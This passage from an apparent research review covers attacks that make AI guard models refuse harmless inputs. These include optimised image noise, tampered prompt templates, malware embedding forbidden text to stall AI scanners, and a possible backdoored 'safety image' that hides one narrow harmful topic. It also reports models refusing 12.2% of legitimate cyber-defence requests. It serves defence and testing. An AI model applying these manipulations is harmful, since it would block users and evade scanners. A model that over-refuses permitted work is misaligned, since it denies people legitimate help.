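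*The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, which Shi, Yin and colleagues presented at the KDD conference in August 2026, extended the idea to guard models. These check each request before the main model sees it and block those they classify as unsafe. Shi and colleagues altered ordinary photographs from two collections, TextVQA and VQAv2, and paired each one with ten realistic requests, such as removing the background or reading a sign. The table gives the percentage of these harmless inputs that each guard flagged as unsafe at the stronger of two noise levels.

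| Guard model | TextVQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 82.8 | 84.3 |
| LLaVA-Guard | 79.2 | 78.7 |
| Qwen-Guard | 85.9 | 83.2 |
| ShieldVLM | 75.6 | 77.2 |

Without the noise, the guards flagged almost nothing, partly because Shi and colleagues kept only pictures that Llama Guard accepted and replaced requests that caused false alarms. This selection doesn't explain why the rates were around 80% with the noise.

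The claim that people can't see the noise is weaker. Shi and colleagues support it with example pictures and a computed measure of perceptual distance, on which 0 means identical. The stronger noise scored 0.31 and the fainter noise 0.21, so some viewers might notice the stronger version. But the attack doesn't depend on the stronger noise, since Llama Guard still flagged 78.4% of the TextVQA inputs and 80.5% of the VQAv2 inputs with the fainter noise.

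When the guard raises a false alarm, the request ends before it reaches the main model, so a Magic Image attached to that model can't help. The guard can also be made to give a false reason. Shi and colleagues steered Llama Guard towards a chosen category, and it labelled 80.6% of the harmless inputs in that test as violent crime. A platform that suspends accounts after repeated violations could therefore suspend someone for uploading holiday photographs. Shi and colleagues also expect frustrated users to turn safety features off, but they did not test this.

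False refusals already obstruct legitimate work when nobody causes them deliberately. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned cyber-defence competition, in which every request was legitimate. The models refused 291 of them, or 12.2%. They refused 30.5% of requests containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without such terms.

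*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) presents evidence that safety training teaches models to associate harmless cues with refusal. Röttger and colleagues suspected something similar about alarming words. An attacker can then cause a refusal by planting such a cue. Altered pictures may work similarly, because Llama Guard's vision encoder represented the pictures Shi and colleagues altered as much more similar to unsafe images than the originals were.

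Attackers have already tried to provoke refusals in real attacks, using text that needs no optimisation. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) describes spyware with a header apparently meant to stop an AI scanner before it reaches the malicious code. In August 2026, the security company ESET reported a similar trick in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used against targets in Ukraine. According to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026), the script contained a comment about nuclear weapons that did nothing in the code.

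These cases show that attackers want to cause false refusals, but not that they succeed. The reports describe the text's purpose but include no confirmed case of malware escaping detection because of it. Schneier on Security points out that conventional scanning methods still work on such files.

### Who controls the input?

An operator can store a defensive image on its own server and attach it to every request, so users can't remove it. But if the service accepts uploads, a user can send another image optimised to suppress refusals, and the model will process both. Xia and colleagues tested their standalone image only on text requests, so it is unclear which image would have more influence.

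The victim may be the person who uploads the picture. Someone who finds an altered photograph on social media and asks a model about it has no reason to suspect that the photograph will make the model refuse.

An AI agent that browses the web can take in a harmful input without anyone uploading it. In *From Shield to Target* (2026), the attacker plants text in third-party content and waits for an agent to read it, but can't choose the user's task or make the agent visit a particular page. When the agent reads the text, it also reaches the agent's guard model. The attack aims to make the guard waste computing time, and it can succeed even if the guard correctly blocks the content. A planted picture could plausibly reach a guard in the same way.

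A third party can also tamper with the software between the user and the model. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attack that inserts short, innocent-looking text into the templates that wrap users' requests. Users unknowingly send the altered requests, and the safeguard blocks most of them. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) demonstrates such attacks and notes that inspecting the client software and its configuration files can remove the threat.

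### A safety image from someone else

The compromised template is the closest published parallel to a "safety image" that an operator downloads or buys. Making a Magic Image takes labelled data and access to the model's weights, so a small company might prefer one made by somebody else. Once installed, the image would affect every request. The company can't tell what the image does by looking at its pixels, whereas it can read a handwritten safety prompt.

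An image that suppressed refusals in general would fail an ordinary safety test, so an attacker might instead optimise one that improves refusals in general but makes the model answer one narrow kind of harmful request. No published study appears to have tried this with a defensive image. The two-part loss would allow it in principle, because each request has its own target, but it is unknown whether a single image could be that selective.

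Such a weakness would be hard to find with a standard test set. Suppose the affected topic makes up 1% of harmful requests, and the buyer tests the image on 200 harmful requests chosen at random. The chance that none concerns the topic is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Even if two did and the model answered both, the refusal rate would fall by only one percentage point, which looks like ordinary variation.

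Testing each topic separately works better, but it takes many requests. Even if the model refuses all 30 harmful requests on a topic, its true failure rate on that topic could be almost 10%. The buyer also has to think of the right topic.

### Does publishing defences help attackers?

A paper on a defensive image may give an attacker a working optimisation procedure, and often a link to the code. The attacker then needs different targets and data, which may take less work than building the system from scratch. Attackers also learn from publications what a defence looks like and how it was trained, which helps them design an adaptive attack.

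One argument for publishing is that attackers already have the underlying methods. Researchers were optimising images to jailbreak models before the Magic Image existed, and Xia and colleagues adapted that approach for defence. Open testing also finds weaknesses that a defence's developers missed, as when Nasr and colleagues broke RPO. Shi and colleagues have published their code, which developers of guard models can use to look for false alarms, but attackers can use it too.

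The history and the value of outside testing are both well documented. There is much less evidence on whether defensive papers lead to more attacks. None of the studies discussed here measures this, and the malware cases used plain text that was not based on research on optimised images.

Repurposing an existing method isn't always easy, either. Shao and colleagues adapted two earlier attacks to produce false refusals on LLaVA-1.5. One made the model refuse only 2% of harmless questions, and the other 51% to 65%. The method they designed for the purpose reached 88% to 94%. Published code therefore saves an attacker some work, but how much depends on how close its original purpose is to the new one.

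On balance, withholding the general idea of a defensive image would protect little, since the attacks came first. There is more reason to withhold a finished image that suppresses refusals on a widely used model, because someone could use it without any expertise.

### Testing refusals in both directions

Before deploying an optimised input, an operator should measure how often the model refuses both harmful and borderline requests. As controls, the operator should run the same requests without the optimised image and with a plain image of the same size.

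Guard models also need to be tested for false positives, as *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* recommends. Shi and colleagues want future guards to resist both attacks that make them block safe content and attacks that make them allow harmful content. Testing a guard on ordinary photographs isn't enough, because the guards in Shi's study made almost no mistakes until someone altered the pictures.

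### Checking where a file came from

A digital signature can show who issued an image and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether the issuer had good intentions or labelled the training data correctly. Shao and colleagues make a similar point about pictures from "trusted sources", since the attacker in their scenario is a large technology company that users may trust.

An operator with access to the model's weights can avoid the problem by making its own image from data it has checked. An outside supplier could publish its training requests, targets and code with the image, so that the buyer could repeat the optimisation and compare how the two images behave. The pixels would probably differ, since different starting pictures lead to different results, but a large difference in refusals on one topic would be a warning sign.

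### Filtering or transforming uploads

Small changes to an uploaded picture can disrupt optimised noise. Shi and colleagues tested three simple transformations on Llama Guard, using the fainter noise. Without them, Llama Guard flagged 78.4% of the harmless inputs. JPEG compression reduced this to 71.2%, blurring to 67.0% and smoothing to 61.4%, so the attack still worked on most inputs. An attacker who knew about the transformation might do better.

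Stronger treatment reduces false refusals but makes the model less accurate. Shao and colleagues found that adding random noise cut false refusals on LLaVA-1.5 from over 90% to almost none, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 92% to about 80%. Cleaning pictures with an image-generating model also nearly eliminated the refusals, but accuracy fell to 78% and response time rose by 13%.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many uploads are malicious. Let p be that share. Without random noise, LLaVA answered about 3% of questions about the attacked pictures correctly. Suppose that adding noise restores accuracy on those pictures to the same 80% as on others, which is probably optimistic. The benefit outweighs the cost when

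p × (80 − 3) > (1 − p) × (92 − 80)

This gives p > 12/89, so adding noise to every upload prevents more wrong answers than it causes only if more than about 13% of pictures are malicious. An operator could limit the added errors by transforming a picture only after the guard flags it, then checking whether the guard's verdict changes. The operator should also avoid transforming its own defensive image, because blurring or compression could weaken that too.

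### Using a second check

A second guard model may be more useful than a transformation, because these attacks rarely transfer from one guard to another. When Shi and colleagues tried pictures made for one guard on the other three, no more than 3.7% of the inputs caused a false alarm. They attribute this to differences between the guards' vision encoders.

The operator still has to decide what happens when only one guard flags a request. Suppose each guard misses 10% of harmful requests, independently of the other. If the operator blocks a request only when both guards flag it, the system misses 19%. If one flag is enough, the system misses only 1%, but an attacker can cause a false refusal by fooling either guard. Sending requests with a single flag to a person, or to a slower and more careful check, avoids both problems but takes more work.

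A second guard also helps less if the attacker knows which two models are in use and has the weights of both. In a small test with ten pairs of pictures and questions, Shao and colleagues altered pictures to affect three chat models at once, and the models refused 80% to 90% of the time.

ESET recommends that malware scanners not rely on a single language model to decide whether code is safe, and that they treat a missing answer as a reason for further checks, according to ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026). If a scanner passes a file after the model refuses to analyse it, attackers can evade detection by triggering a refusal. A scanner can instead treat the refusal as a warning and send the file to another tool or a human analyst.
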